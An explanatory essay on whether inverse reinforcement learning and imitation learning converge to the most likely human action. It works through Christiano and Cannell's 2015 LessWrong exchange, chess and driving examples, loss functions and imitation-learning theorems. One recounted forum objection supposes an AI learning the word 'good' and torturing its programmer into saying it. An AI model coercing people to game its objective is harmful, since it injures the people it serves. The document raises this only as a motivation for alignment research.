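# Do inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning converge to the most likely human action?

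## The 2015 claim and the concepts needed to assess it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations numerically, under which that behaviour would make sense. Imitation learning uses the same kind of record to produce a program that behaves as the person did, without inferring goals. IRL interests people who work on keeping advanced AI under human control, partly because it seems to offer a way to improve on the person's behaviour, which copying cannot. A program that copies a chess player repeats the player's blunders, but one built around the player's aim could in principle search for better ways to win.

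In April 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned that advantage. He thought that most existing IRL models, and possibly all of them, would end up doing whatever the human was most likely to do in every situation, given unlimited data and a detailed enough description of the situation. If so, inferring the human's goals leads to behavior that imitation could have produced directly.

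### The exchange between Christiano and Cannell

The remark comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. *Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala, 2015) had discussed how an AI might come to form the same concepts as people. One commenter objected that an AI could learn the word "good" and then torture its programmer into saying it. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a strong interest in neuroscience, answered that IRL could solve this problem. He proposed fitting a large model to a large record of human behaviour and defining the AI's utility function (the thread's term for a reward function) as the component of that model that best explains what people do. He argued that people reveal their preferences in the consequences of their decisions, and that a powerful enough inference system could recover them. An engineer could then combine the recovered function with a better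 model of the world and a longer planning horizon than any human has.

Cannell granted that extracting a reusable utility function is harder than predicting a human's decision. He guessed that, with unlimited computing power and perfect training data, prediction would take a line or two of code in a suitable programming language, and extracting the utility function would take a few hundred.

Christiano agreed that such powerful inference would give the learner an excellent model of human behaviour, but he objected to the step of extracting the human's goals from it. The programmer has labelled one component "utility function", but the model can fit the data well without representing the human's goals in that component. Cannell had stressed that his framework added only a few lines of mathematics, and that near-infinite data would swamp so small an assumption. Christiano replied that the same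 data would also override the division between goals and everything else, which was the reason for having the framework. He had also warned about models of the form "rational behaviour plus noise". To predict which things a person won't have time to think about, the noise term must describe how the person thinks, and Christiano suspected that it would end up as complex as the brain.

Cannell thought this focused too much on the inside of the model. He wanted to judge the agent by whether it does better at the task than the experts who supplied the data, and he proposed a test. Researchers would take the program that DeepMind, an AI laboratory, had built to learn Atari video games from the score. They would withhold the score, infer a reward from recordings of expert human play, and compare the resulting agent with the same network trained to copy the experts. Cannell expected the copy to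 pick up human errors and level off at human strength, while the IRL agent would learn something close to the score function and approach the strength of the original program.

Christiano agreed that the experiment could "probably" produce better behaviour than a supervised learner, which learns to reproduce human play from labelled examples. But he denied that existing approaches would scale to perfect play outside extremely simple environments, even with infinite computing power and unlimited data. His reason was the convergence claim, that the models in the literature would come to reproduce exactly what he called the "modal human policy".

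Christiano hedged the claim in ways that affect how it can be tested. He began with "I think" and referred to "most (all?)" models, so a single counterexample would refute only the stronger reading, that the claim holds for all of them. The claim covers the IRL models published by 2015, not every possible model. It applies only in the limit of infinite data and a rich enough state space, so it doesn't cover what happens with a thousand games. Christiano added that making the point clear would require fixing a particular model. He invited Cannell to name one and asked whether Cannell had a counterexample in mind. Christiano did not prove the claim or present his argument as a proof.

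Christiano also described a way to avoid this problem. A learner starts with a prior, a weighting of the possible reward functions before it sees any data, and the prior can favour simple ones. He said that in an Atari game, one could probably get optimal play by relying heavily on such a prior and giving the demonstrations little weight. The learner could then treat some human decisions as mistakes, because only a contrived reward would explain them. He called this approach very delicate. It is also hard to reconcile with Cannell's wish to let the data dominate, because giving the demonstrations more weight favours the contrived reward.

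Cannell responded by revising his own design rather than citing a published model. He proposed limiting the complexity of the learned world model to roughly that of the human cortex, training it first on data in which nobody acts, and then fitting the reward. In a closing recap, he wrote that he and Christiano had agreed that IRL could clearly surpass the modal human policy, at least in Atari. That overstates Christiano's concession, since he had said only "probably" and was discussing a supervised learner. They still disagreed about the general case. Christiano expected the more elaborate priors to get "pretty hairy" and doubted that the resulting systems could compete with agents built by more direct methods. Cannell came to think that a full version of IRL seems to require reverse engineering the brain.

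### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano's side of the argument draws on a thought experiment from an earlier essay. Practical IRL has too little data and computing power, so he removed both limits to see whether the problem would still be hard. Suppose we have unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and judged it wide open. He thought it would still be very tough in a toy universe with simple decisions. The essay also appears as *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* on Arbital, a website that carried his writing on AI control.

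The table lists what the human would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. If the human would sometimes do one thing and sometimes another in the same situation, the entries have to be probabilities. Recording more choices could not add anything to the table, so any remaining difficulty lies in inferring goals from behaviour, and better prediction won't remove it.

Machine learning normally ranks models by accuracy, but that ranking does not help when the goal is to outperform the person being modelled. Christiano wrote that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a learner needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard, whereas an accurate model reproduces both. The learner therefore needs an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices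 depart from the ones that would best serve the person's goals. Christiano called the error model "the main affair" and found the existing ones very crude. Some add random noise to the observations of the expert's behaviour, and others treat the expert's choices as random with a bias towards better actions. He doubted that a realistic account of human imperfection would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

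He thought IRL could work in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He contrasted these with designing a city or running a company. Board games and Atari resemble driving more closely because the goal is simple and everybody knows it. Success in these games would be evidence about Christiano's convergence claim, which is about IRL models in general, but much weaker evidence about whether IRL can infer human values.

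### States, rewards and planners in a game of chess

In chess, a state describes the position on the board, whose turn it is and, optionally, every move so far. An action is a legal move. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each available action in each state. If a policy always makes the same move in a given position, that move has probability 1. The demonstrator is the human or program whose recorded choices the learner trains on.

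A reward function assigns a number to each state. In chess, it could assign 1 to a position in which the player has just won and 0 to every other position. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per move, a win worth 1 now is worth about 0.90 if it comes ten moves later and about 0.67 if it comes forty moves later, so a player who discounts prefers a quicker win.

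In the thread under Kaj_Sotala's post Cannell wrote out how these pieces fit together. Let p(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In chess this covers the uncertainty about the opponent's reply. Then:

- Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over all next states s′
- V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a
- policy(s) = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

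Q is the value of a move: the average, over the positions that may follow, of the reward there plus the discounted value of playing on. V is the value of a position to someone who will make the best move in it. The last line picks that move. (Cannell's comment has V(s) where the first line needs V(s′), evidently a slip.)

A planner is a procedure that turns a reward function into actions. The three lines above describe an ideal planner, which follows every continuation to its end. Chess programs search only a small part of the tree. A human player also has a planner, but a flawed one that looks a few moves ahead and overlooks things. Two players who both want only to win will make different moves if one of them calculates further. IRL's promise depends on separating the reward function from the planner, so that the human's reward function can be kept while the human's planner is replaced.

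IRL uses the equations in reverse, inferring the reward from known moves. In Cannell's version, the world model p and the discount factor γ are also unknown. Cannell rightly worried that, because the reward and the world model are multiplied together, one might stand in for the other. For example, a player who grabs a pawn and loses the game may have wanted the pawn, or may have wanted to win and wrongly believed that the pawn would help. The first explanation attributes the odd move to the player's reward, and the second to the player's world model. Cannell's own example, which fails if taken literally, suggested that the learner could set the reward to 1 everywhere and explain everything through the model. If every state has reward 1 and play never ends, every action has the same value, 1/(1 − γ), so the equations don't predict which action the player will choose.

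Christiano pointed out another substitution. Cannell's states are entire histories, so they include the action just taken, and a reward function on them can equal 1 whenever that action matches the predicted human action. In the convergence claim, a rich state space is one whose states are detailed enough for the reward to depend on the last action.

Imitation learning requires none of this. In its simplest form, a network receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, and training raises the probability of the moves the demonstrator made. The resulting network, called a clone, represents winning only if that helps it predict those moves.

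### The sampled clone, the modal policy and the optimal policy

A clone outputs probabilities, but a game requires a move, and there is more than one way to choose a move from those probabilities. The modal human policy is therefore not identical to the supervised learner that just reproduces human ability, but the difference was not discussed in the thread. Cannell said that the "modal human policy" sounded identical to that learner, and that beating it was what mattered. Christiano answered "Yes" and asked for an IRL model that could do so.

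Suppose a club player has three reasonable-looking moves. The figures in this example are invented. To make the moves comparable, we assume the same strong player finishes every game after the move.

| Move | How often the club player makes it | Chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a loose pawn | 60% | 50% |
| Quiet rook move | 30% | 80% |
| King move | 10% | 10% |

A sampled clone draws its move from the predicted probabilities. If the prediction is perfect, it captures the pawn in 60 per cent of games, moves the rook in 30 per cent and wins 55 per cent overall, like the club player. The modal policy takes the demonstrator's most likely action, so it captures the pawn every time and wins 50 per cent of games. The optimal policy moves the rook every time and wins 80 per cent.

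In this position the modal policy does worse than the human it is based on. If the frequencies of the top two moves were swapped, so that the club player found the rook move 60 per cent of the time and captured the pawn 30 per cent of the time, the sampled clone would win 64 per cent of its games. The modal policy would win 80 per cent and coincide with the optimal policy, although nobody had inferred a goal. So a policy that converges to the most likely human action can play better or worse than the human, depending on whether the player's most common move is a good one.

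The distinction also resolves an apparent tension in Christiano's reply about Atari, where he said both that an IRL agent would probably beat a supervised learner and that IRL models converge to the modal human policy. Both can be true, even in the limit, if the supervised learner is a sampled clone, because a player who always makes the experts' most common choice may well outscore the experts. Cannell's forecast that the copy would level off at human strength fits a sampled clone but needn't hold for the modal policy. An experiment in which IRL beats a sampled clone would therefore not refute Christiano's conjecture.

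### What the claim combines

The conjecture describes the result of several steps, and its truth could depend on any of them. From endless games starting at the position in the original table, the learner would find out how often the player chooses each move (60, 30 and 10 per cent), but not why. A player who wants to win but misjudges the capture could choose moves at the same frequencies in this position as a player who enjoys taking pawns. The learner may be able to distinguish the two using games from other positions, but only if it assumes that the player's goal is fairly simple and stays the same across positions.

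A model of how often a player makes each move still needs a rule for choosing one. Sampling from those frequencies reproduces the player's behavior, while always choosing the most common move gives the modal policy. Neither rule depends on the player's goals, so a plain imitation learner can switch between them without inferring a reward, and any resulting gain or loss should not be attributed to IRL.

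The planner chooses moves according to the reward that IRL has already inferred. If that reward is for winning, a planner that looks further ahead than the club player will find the rook move, which no copy of the player's choices would make in this position. If the reward is for making the predicted human move, even the strongest planner will capture the pawn, and extra search will only make it more certain to do so.

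The reward the learner infers depends in turn on the error model. Christiano complained in the thread that most IRL models assume that the probability of an action depends only on its payoff. If the model also makes the usual assumption that better actions are more likely, the learner must infer from the 60 per cent that capturing the pawn is the best move available and that the rook move is worth less. A planner that maximises those inferred payoffs captures the pawn, which is the modal policy. A learner whose prior permits only rewards for winning would have to treat the captures as errors and would fit the record less well, an exception Christiano had allowed for. Otherwise, the learner can infer the rook move from these games only by assuming that this player tends to overrate captures, and no number of further games from the same position can establish that.

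## What imitation learning converges to with unlimited data

In 2015 Cannell equated the "modal human policy" with a supervised learner, and Christiano agreed. Whether a supervised learner matches that policy depends on the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, and on the rule the trained program uses to pick its move. For example, suppose that players who reach a certain chess position push a pawn 45 per cent of the time, develop a knight 35 per cent of the time and castle 20 per cent of the time, and that the learner has seen so many of their games that sampling error has vanished.

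### Log loss, zero-one loss and squared error

Most clones train on log loss. If the clone gave probability q(a) to the move a that the player made, the loss for that move is log(1/q(a)), so moves to which the clone gave little probability are expensive. Write p(a) for the human frequency of each move. Over endless games the average loss is

Σ p(a) log(1/q(a)) = Σ p(a) log(1/p(a)) + Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

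The left side is the cross-entropy. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the players' choices, about 1.05 with natural logarithms, which does not depend on the clone. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities are exactly 45, 35 and 20 per cent.

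Zero-one loss counts wrong predictions. A clone that draws its move from q matches the player's move with probability Σ p(a)q(a), which is an average of 45, 35 and 20 per cent weighted by q. This average is highest when q puts all its weight on the 45 per cent move, so the best clone under this loss pushes the pawn every time.

| Clone's probabilities (pawn / knight / castle) | Log loss | Share of wrong predictions |
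|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.10 | 66.7% |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 1.05 | 63.5% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.70 | 56.8% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 55.0% |

A program that perfectly copies the players' move frequencies thus matches their moves less often than one that always pushes the pawn. When researchers score clones by the share of human moves they predict, the modal policy does best, but in this position even it cannot get above 45 per cent.

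Squared error is common where actions are numbers, such as steering angles. Suppose drivers approach a pillar, and 45 per cent steer 30 degrees left, 35 per cent steer 30 degrees right and 20 per cent steer 40 degrees right. For a network that outputs a single angle x, the average squared error equals the variance of the drivers' angles plus the squared distance between x and their mean. The network can only affect the distance, so it outputs the mean, which is 5 degrees right. No driver does this, and it leads into the pillar. More data only fixes the answer more precisely. (Absolute error would yield the median, 30 degrees right, which is a sensible action but not the most common one.)

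The problem comes more from having a single output than from squaring the error. If the network has one output per option, and each is compared with 1 if the driver chose that option and 0 if not, squared error also converges to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, because those are the averages of the ones and zeros. Log loss has its own problem with continuous actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports a result of Simchowitz and colleagues that neither log loss nor zero-one loss is enough to imitate a demonstrator who always takes one exact real-valued action. Dividing the range into a finite set of actions, like the moves in a board game, removes that obstacle.

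If the demonstrator always makes the same move in a given position, log loss and zero-one loss lead to the same policy in the limit. Much of the theory covers only such demonstrators, which may be one reason it is easy to confuse the supervised learner with the modal policy. People who play the same position many times rarely make the same move every time.

A recent survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), could encourage the same confusion when it contrasts imitation with distillation, in which one network learns from another network's outputs. The survey describes the imitator as learning to mimic a "hard label", the action the expert took, and the distilled network as learning to match the expert's full distribution. This is accurate for a single label. But if an expert turns right at a junction 80 per cent of the time, a thousand recorded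 approaches contain about 800 right turns, and the average log loss over them is nearly the same as if every example were labelled with the 80/20 distribution. Training on full distributions therefore takes less data but converges to the same result.

So a network trained on log loss converges to the human frequencies, and somebody still has to decide how it chooses an action from them. One option between sampling and always taking the most likely action is to square the probabilities and rescale them, which gives about 55, 34 and 11 per cent. Cannell's identification holds under zero-one loss, or under log loss if the program then takes its most likely action.

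### From one position to whole games

A game contains many positions, and a clone's small errors could add up. The probability of a whole game is a product of the player's move probabilities and the probabilities with which the environment (here the opponent) responds. When we divide the game's probability under the demonstrator by its probability under the clone, the environment's factors cancel. The KL divergence between their distributions over games is then the sum, over the moves of a game, of the divergence at each position, averaged over the positions the demonstrator reaches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the connection to training: a clone's log loss, beyond the lowest its policy class allows, equals its divergence over whole trajectories beyond the lowest the class allows. (A policy class is the set of policies the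 network could represent.)

The standard guarantee for a finite number of games comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). It bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's and the demonstrator's distributions over trajectories. This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. With n recorded games and N policies in the class, log-loss cloning keeps the distance below 2 log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies, 10,000 games and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.004. It holds even if the demonstrator chooses at random and plays badly.

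This is the formal version of the 45/35/20 result. As n grows, the games of a clone that samples its moves become statistically indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, so its expected score approaches the demonstrator's, whether it started out higher or lower.

How quickly the shortfall shrinks depends on whether the demonstrator randomises. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of games, so a hundred times as many games make the bound a hundred times smaller. For a demonstrator who randomises, the leading term is proportional to 1/√n, so the same increase makes it only ten times smaller. They also prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general. When total reward is bounded and the same policy applies at every step, their bounds for log loss have no separate factor for task length, unlike their bound for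 zero-one loss. In their experiments with trained programs as demonstrators, on a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not increase the clone's shortfall.

These results assume realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the demonstrator. This can be at best approximately true for a human player and an actual network, and the gap can matter even with unlimited data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives a construction that translates roughly into chess as follows. One available clone is perfect except after a rare opening, where it gives very low probability to every move the demonstrator makes for the rest of the game, so its log loss builds up with each move. Another clone is slightly wrong after a more common opening. Minimizing log loss selects the second clone, whose error in Hellinger distance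 can exceed that of the best available clone by a factor that grows with the length of the game.

Some results relax realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the expert, but replace it with other assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for policies derived from a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the excess KL divergence over the best policy in the class shrinks at a 1/n rate without realizability. This is compatible with the chess construction, in which the policy with the lowest KL divergence is a poor choice by another measure. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) drops realizability and instead makes a structural assumption about the environment.

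*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) supposes that noise has corrupted the expert's recorded actions and compares the learner with the expert's uncorrupted policy. Ordinary log-loss cloning would converge to the noisy behaviour. Recovering the uncorrupted policy requires assumptions about the noise, and the paper's algorithm takes an upper bound on the noise and a class of deterministic policies as inputs. Noise spread evenly over the wrong moves could not have produced the chess frequencies above, because it would have made the knight move and castling equally common.

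### Histories that never repeat

Christiano's claim concerns a rich state space. In the richest one, each state is the entire history so far. No state then occurs twice within one continuing life, so a learner cannot estimate action probabilities by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in a given state. It has to generalise from one history to another, so the 45/35/20 argument might seem to no longer apply.

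*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) shows that convergence is still possible when the environment never resets and both the environment and the demonstrator may depend on everything that has happened. The result does not require the Markov property, under which a compact current state contains everything relevant to the future. It does assume that the demonstrator belongs to a countable list of candidate policies, such as all computer programs that compute one, and that the imitator can ask the demonstrator to act in its place.

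The imitator keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. Suppose there are three leading candidates, and their probabilities for pushing the pawn, developing the knight and castling are 45/35/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20. The imitator pushes the pawn with probability 40 per cent, develops the knight with 30 and castles with 20. With the remaining 10 per cent, it asks the demonstrator to move. It asks less often as the candidates come to agree.

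A parameter α sets how small a candidate's weight can be before the imitator ignores it. The true demonstrator, whose starting weight is w, stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, because the sum over all time of the cubed differences has a finite expected value. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking also has a finite expected value, so questions become rare, though they may never stop. The limit is again the full distribution, with no tendency towards the most likely action.

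The theorem is much more informative about the limit than about how long it takes to get there. With three actions, w of one in a thousand and α of one in a million, the bound on that sum for the questions is about 7 × 10²², which is finite but useless as a forecast. In Cohen and colleagues' toy simulation, with about half a million candidates, the imitator did far better, asking about 487 questions on average in 32,768 steps. They say the main weaknesses are that the candidates must include the true model of the demonstrator and that somebody must choose α well without knowing w. They expect that in many real settings no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly.

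### Adversarial imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains two networks against each other instead of training one to predict the demonstrator's actions. One network, a classifier, learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The other is the learner's policy, which acts in the environment and is adjusted so that the classifier fails more often. Training requires the demonstrator's recorded trajectories and practice in the environment, but no further contact with the demonstrator.

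The method matches the occupancy measure, which is how often, with later visits discounted, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σ γᵗ P(the state at time t is s), summed over all times t

For policies that depend only on the current state, matching visits amounts to matching choices. Suppose the discounted number of visits to our chess position is 0.20 per game, made up of 0.09 with the pawn push, 0.07 with the knight move and 0.04 with castling. Dividing each figure by 0.20 gives choice probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent. The same division works in every state the policy visits, so two policies with the same occupancy measure choose each action with the same probability in those states.

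With an ideal classifier, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. Like KL, this divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so in the limit the learner reproduces the demonstrator's full distribution, as a log-loss clone does. Ho and Ermon's objective also contains an optional bonus for randomness. A positive bonus would push the learner towards equal probabilities and away from the modal policy, but they set it to zero in eight of their nine tasks. They derived the method from IRL. They had shown that IRL with an unrestricted cost function, followed by entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also ends with the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

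The gains they report are gains with little data. In the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the adversarial learner matched its demonstrator, a trained program, at every dataset size they tried, while ordinary cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. A learner that practises in the environment finds out where its own mistakes lead, which a clone trained on a fixed record cannot do. With unlimited data and realizability the clone makes no mistakes to recover from, and the advantage goes away. (On a simple reaching task cloning needed fewer demonstrations even in their experiments.)

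### Mode-seeking divergences

Some training objectives have a reputation for concentrating on the most common behaviour, so one might expect them to converge to the modal policy. The KL divergence between the human's action distribution p and the clone's distribution q differs depending on its direction. Log loss minimises the forward direction, Σ p log(p/q), which becomes infinite if the clone gives zero probability to something the human does. The reverse direction, Σ q log(q/p), penalises the clone for doing things the human seldom does. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

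Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so minimizing either one leads to 45/35/20 if the policy class contains the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon show that a family of divergences can replace Jensen–Shannon in their method, and any of them that is zero only at a perfect match gives the same limit.

Forward and reverse KL give different results when the policy class is too small. If the clone must always play one fixed move, forward KL is infinite whichever move it picks. Reverse KL is log(1/p), where p is the human's probability of playing that move, which gives 0.80 for the pawn push, 1.05 for the knight move and 1.61 for castling. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the pawn push, which is the modal policy. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that a model restricted to one component of a mixture picks the component with the largest weight. *TMPO*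 (2026), on image generators, describes reverse KL as letting a policy collapse onto one mode "without penalty". The individual terms for the neglected moves are indeed zero, but the total is still 0.80, compared with 0 for the full distribution, so a clone that could represent all three moves would lower its loss by doing so.

With continuous actions, the policy is often restricted to a bell curve, which has a single peak. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through an example where the target has two peaks. Forward KL centres the curve on the overall mean, between the peaks, while reverse KL fits it to one of them. For the drivers, forward KL again gives the curve centred 5 degrees right, towards the pillar. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) reports this problem in reinforcement learning, where mode-covering updates can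 make a policy choose actions that match no mode and perform poorly.

A clone of the drivers trained with reverse KL avoids the pillar, but it may not choose the most common action. Suppose the drivers' angles scatter by about 5 degrees around each of the three choices. The two rightward swerves, at 30 and 40 degrees, then blend into one cluster containing 55 per cent of the drivers. A single bell curve fitted to that cluster has a reverse KL of about 0.60, compared with 0.80 for one fitted to the leftward cluster. The clone therefore swerves right, although the most common manoeuvre, and the highest peak in the distribution, is on the left. Training can also get stuck on the smaller cluster, because reverse KL has a local minimum at each.

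### What unlimited data does not cover

All of these limits apply only to states that the demonstrator reaches. In any other state, log loss does not depend on what the clone would do, and the ratio that recovers a policy from its occupancy measure is zero divided by zero. Even an endless record of behaviour therefore contains less than Christiano's lookup table, because the record covers only situations that occur.

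A perfect clone that samples its moves in an unchanged environment reaches only the states the demonstrator reached. It can reach other states when it meets new opponents, or when its programmer changes how it picks moves. The modal policy makes only moves that the player sometimes makes, so infinite data would cover it, but the positions it reaches can be very rare. If each of forty positions in a game had the 45/35/20 split and the opponent's replies were fixed, a player would make the most common choice all forty times in about one game in 74 trillion. No real dataset would contain such a game. A clone could therefore be well within the Hellinger bound and still rely entirely on generalisation along the one line that the modal policy plays.

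Even unlimited data also cannot supply information that the demonstrators had but the record lacks. Suppose 40 per cent of the players in our position are short of time, which the record doesn't show. They push the pawn 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else pushes it 15 per cent of the time. The clone converges to the overall rate of 45 per cent, which is right for neither group, and it pushes the pawn at that rate whether or not its own clock is running out. Adding the clock to the state fixes this.

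Pooling several people's games creates the same problem, with the player's identity as the missing information. The 45/35/20 split could come from players who never vary, with 45 per cent always pushing the pawn, 35 per cent always developing the knight and 20 per cent always castling. The "most likely human action" is then the most common choice among the players, and it may not describe how any particular person plays across a whole game.

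Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, show how badly the average can perform. With unlimited data, they note, the clone's probability for an action is the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by how likely each expert is to be the one in that state. They trained two programs to walk to the corner of a ten-by-ten grid, with a penalty of 1 per step, while making any clone of the pair perform as badly as possible. The programs learned to take detours and stand still in places. The average penalty is 9 for an optimal walker and was 15.27 for the pair, but it was 45.18 for their clone, trained on a million steps, about three times that of the experts it copied. Human experts don't try to sabotage their imitators, so this is close to a worst case, but it proves that a clone of competent players can be incompetent even with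 ample data.

In that experiment the clone saw only the current square. A clone that sees the whole history can infer whom it is copying. In the population where nobody varies, a pawn push rules out everyone except the pawn-pushers, and a clone that samples its moves will go on playing as one of them. It now mixes players from game to game instead of from move to move, so its games again look like games that somebody in the pool would have played. A modal policy that sees the whole game pushes the pawn and then takes the most common move among pawn-pushers at each turn, whereas one that sees only the board takes the most common move among everyone who reaches the position and may switch from one group's plan to another's halfway through.

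## When the most likely human move is better than the human

The modal policy always plays the most common human move, so its quality depends on how good that move is. Suppose that in one chess position players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and make each of three different errors 20 per cent of the time. The modal policy is right more often than an individual player here, because the best move is the most common one and the policy always plays it. In a second position, players still find the best move 40 per cent of the time, but 45 per cent of them make the same tempting error and 15 per cent play something else. The modal policy then always makes that error, so it is right less often than an individual player.

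### The condition for the vote to succeed

The modal policy always plays the move that humans chose most often in the recorded decisions. If p(a) is the human frequency of move a, this policy plays the best move a* exactly when p(a*) > p(a) for every other move a, leaving ties aside. The best move therefore needs only a plurality of the recorded decisions, not a majority.

The size of the committee also matters. A committee from the first population, breaking ties at random, picks the right move about 45 per cent of the time with three members and about 99 per cent with a hundred. In the second population, larger committees do worse, picking the right move about 41 per cent of the time with three members, 29 per cent with a hundred and 4 per cent with a thousand. Unlimited data corresponds to an infinitely large committee, which always picks the most common move, however narrow its lead and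 whether it is good or bad.

The most common move can also be wrong in a position that most players get right, because their choices may be divided among several good moves. Suppose three moves each preserve a win and 20 per cent of players choose each of them, while the other 40 per cent all make the same blunder. The modal policy then blunders every time, even though 60 per cent of players choose a winning move.

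To outperform a player, the modal policy does not have to find the best move everywhere. In a single position it only needs the most common move to be worth more than the average of the player's moves, weighted by how often the player makes them. Over a whole game, the gains and losses add up:

value of modal policy − value of player = average of Σ [Q(s, m(s)) − V(s)], over the games the modal policy plays

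Here m(s) is the most common move in position s, and Q and V are values assuming that the original player, not an ideal one, chooses all later moves. This identity is the performance difference lemma of reinforcement learning. It implies that a modal policy can outperform the original player even if it picks poor moves in many positions, as long as those moves do little harm. A few serious blunders can also make it worse than the original player, even if it picks good moves nearly everywhere else.

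### Low temperature and the chess transformers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect a name and a definition. They suppose that several experts produce the training data, that each example comes from an expert picked at random, and that a learner with unlimited data minimises log loss. The learner transcends if its expected reward on a test distribution exceeds that of the best single expert:

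R(learner) > max R(expert i), over all experts i

To transcend the experts, a clone must beat the best of them, not just the average. A clone that samples its moves never does so in this setting, because it converges to the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Any gain has to come from how the program picks moves from its predictions.

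Programmers usually control this with a setting called temperature (τ). The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 it is an ordinary sampled clone. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move in the 40/20/20/20 position 57 per cent of the time, and at τ = 0.001 practically always. The formula in the paper exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which gives different values but the same limit as τ approaches 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert if and only if the modal policy does.

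The modal policy provably beats the best expert in two cases. In the first, a single expert plays the best move except that, with a fixed probability, the expert picks a legal move at random. If the expert picks at random 80 per cent of the time and there are four legal moves, the best move is played 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. In the second case, each expert plays perfectly in one part of the game and at random everywhere else. With ten such specialists and thirty legal moves, the best move is played 13 per cent of the time and each of the others 3 per cent, so the modal policy plays perfectly even though nine of the ten experts are guessing. Both proofs assume that errors spread evenly over the legal moves, so neither covers a position where 45 per cent of players make the same mistake.

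The paper also illustrates how the most likely move in pooled data can be the best one even when each expert usually errs. Suppose one expert plays the best move 45 per cent of the time and otherwise errs to the left, while another plays it equally often but otherwise errs to the right. Each expert's most likely action is an error. In the pooled data the best move has 45 per cent and each error 27.5 per cent, so the pair's modal policy plays the best move. If the experts contribute equally to every position and each favours the best move, the pooled data favour it too. The "most likely human action" in Christiano's conjecture can therefore be good or bad depending on whose records the learner has.

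To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to continue the written record of a chess game one character at a time. The networks had 50 million parameters and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is a little above 1500. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, and lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

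At τ = 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. (Another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the network capped at 1000.) Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

For the network capped at 1000, the researchers also used Stockfish to judge individual moves, in positions from 100 games that the network had played at the lowest temperature:

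| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature gained an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but it changed little in most positions and added more than 5 points in some. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player. Even at the lowest temperature, the network chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, so it was still far from optimal, although it played better than the players it learned from.

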